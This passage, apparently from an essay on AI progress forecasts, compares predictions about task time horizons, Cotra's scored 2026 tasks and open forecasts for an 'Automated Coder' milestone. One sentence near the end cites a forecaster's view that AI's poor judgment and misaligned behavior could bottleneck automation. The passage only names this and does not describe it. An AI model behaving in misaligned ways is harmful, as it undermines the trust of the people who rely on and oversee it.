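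To predict a date for automation from a trend, forecasters also need to know how far the trend has to go. AI 2027's *Timelines Forecast* started from an 80% horizon of 15 minutes. Nikola Jurkovic, one of its forecasters, estimated that superhuman programming would require a horizon of a month and a half, while Lifland's central estimate was ten years. Jurkovic's estimate requires about 10 doublings and Lifland's about 16. At seven months per doubling, their dates would differ by more than three and a half years even if the trend held.

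Forecasts of scores also did better than forecasts that a weakness would disappear. But the comparison is unfair, because the people who said hallucination would soon fade included the head of a company selling the product, while most of the score forecasts came from people trying to forecast well. It is also easier to promise "a much, much better place" than to forecast a number. Someone who had forecast the share of false answers on a particular test might have done as well as the people who forecast time horizons.

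Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) allows a somewhat fairer comparison, because Cotra wrote down ten tasks in January and scored them all in August. She had given AI about an 80% chance of doing each of the five easier tasks by the end of the year, and a 20% chance of doing each of the five harder ones.

By mid-August AI had probably done three of the five easier tasks: finishing a Pokémon game, making a simple visual novel and solving the hardest problem at the International Mathematical Olympiad. It had arguably done one of the five harder tasks, producing mathematics worthy of a top journal. If her probabilities were right, AI should have done about four of the easier tasks and one of the harder ones by December.

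Of the harder tasks, organizing a wedding for 100 guests was the furthest from completion, which Cotra attributed to agents' lack of reliability and judgment. Progress exceeded her expectations most in mathematics, where a program can check a proof. This is a small piece of evidence that these weaknesses hold AI back most where work is hard to check.

These results rest on fewer than 20 sets of forecasts, most of them included because they were memorable or because somebody famous made them. The results also aren't independent, since METR's November figure alone determines how four of them turned out. Kinniment and colleagues warn in the title of their update that capabilities are getting harder to measure. If METR later revised that figure to 20 hours, most of the pessimistic forecasts now counted as misses would count as good ones.

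### Forecasts still open

The AI Futures Project now forecasts when AI will reach the *Automated Coder* milestone, the point at which a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for programming. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) put Kokotajlo's median forecast at mid-2028, and in August the group moved its forecasts slightly earlier.

| Forecaster | Forecast | Due |
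|---|---|---|
| *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* | Automated Coder, if progress runs at 75% of AI 2027's pace | Mid-2027 |
| *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* | Automated Coder, if progress runs at 60% of that pace | Early 2028 |
| Brendan Halstead, a co-author of the update | Automated Coder, 60% and 80% likely | January 2030 and January 2035 |
| FutureSearch | Superhuman programming | 2031 |
| Greenblatt | Full automation of AI research, just under 30% likely | End of 2028 |
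| Superforecasters, experts and the public | Eight-hour tasks at 80% success (medians) | 2028, 2030 and 2037 |

Anthropic has predicted extremely capable AI by early 2027. In Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, Greenblatt expects it to be clear by the middle of that year that the prediction was wrong.

The clearest example of a forecast based on obstacles comes from FutureSearch. Its forecasters originally predicted 2032 because they expected research bottlenecks, commercial distractions and government intervention, and they have since moved the date by only one year. Halstead also thinks AI's poor judgment and misaligned behavior could become the bottleneck for an Automated Coder, because technical skill may not make up for them.

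The AI Futures Project bases its dates on the assumption that AI develops as fast as is technically feasible. If governments or companies deliberately slow it down, a missed date will be weak evidence about whether unreliability was the obstacle.
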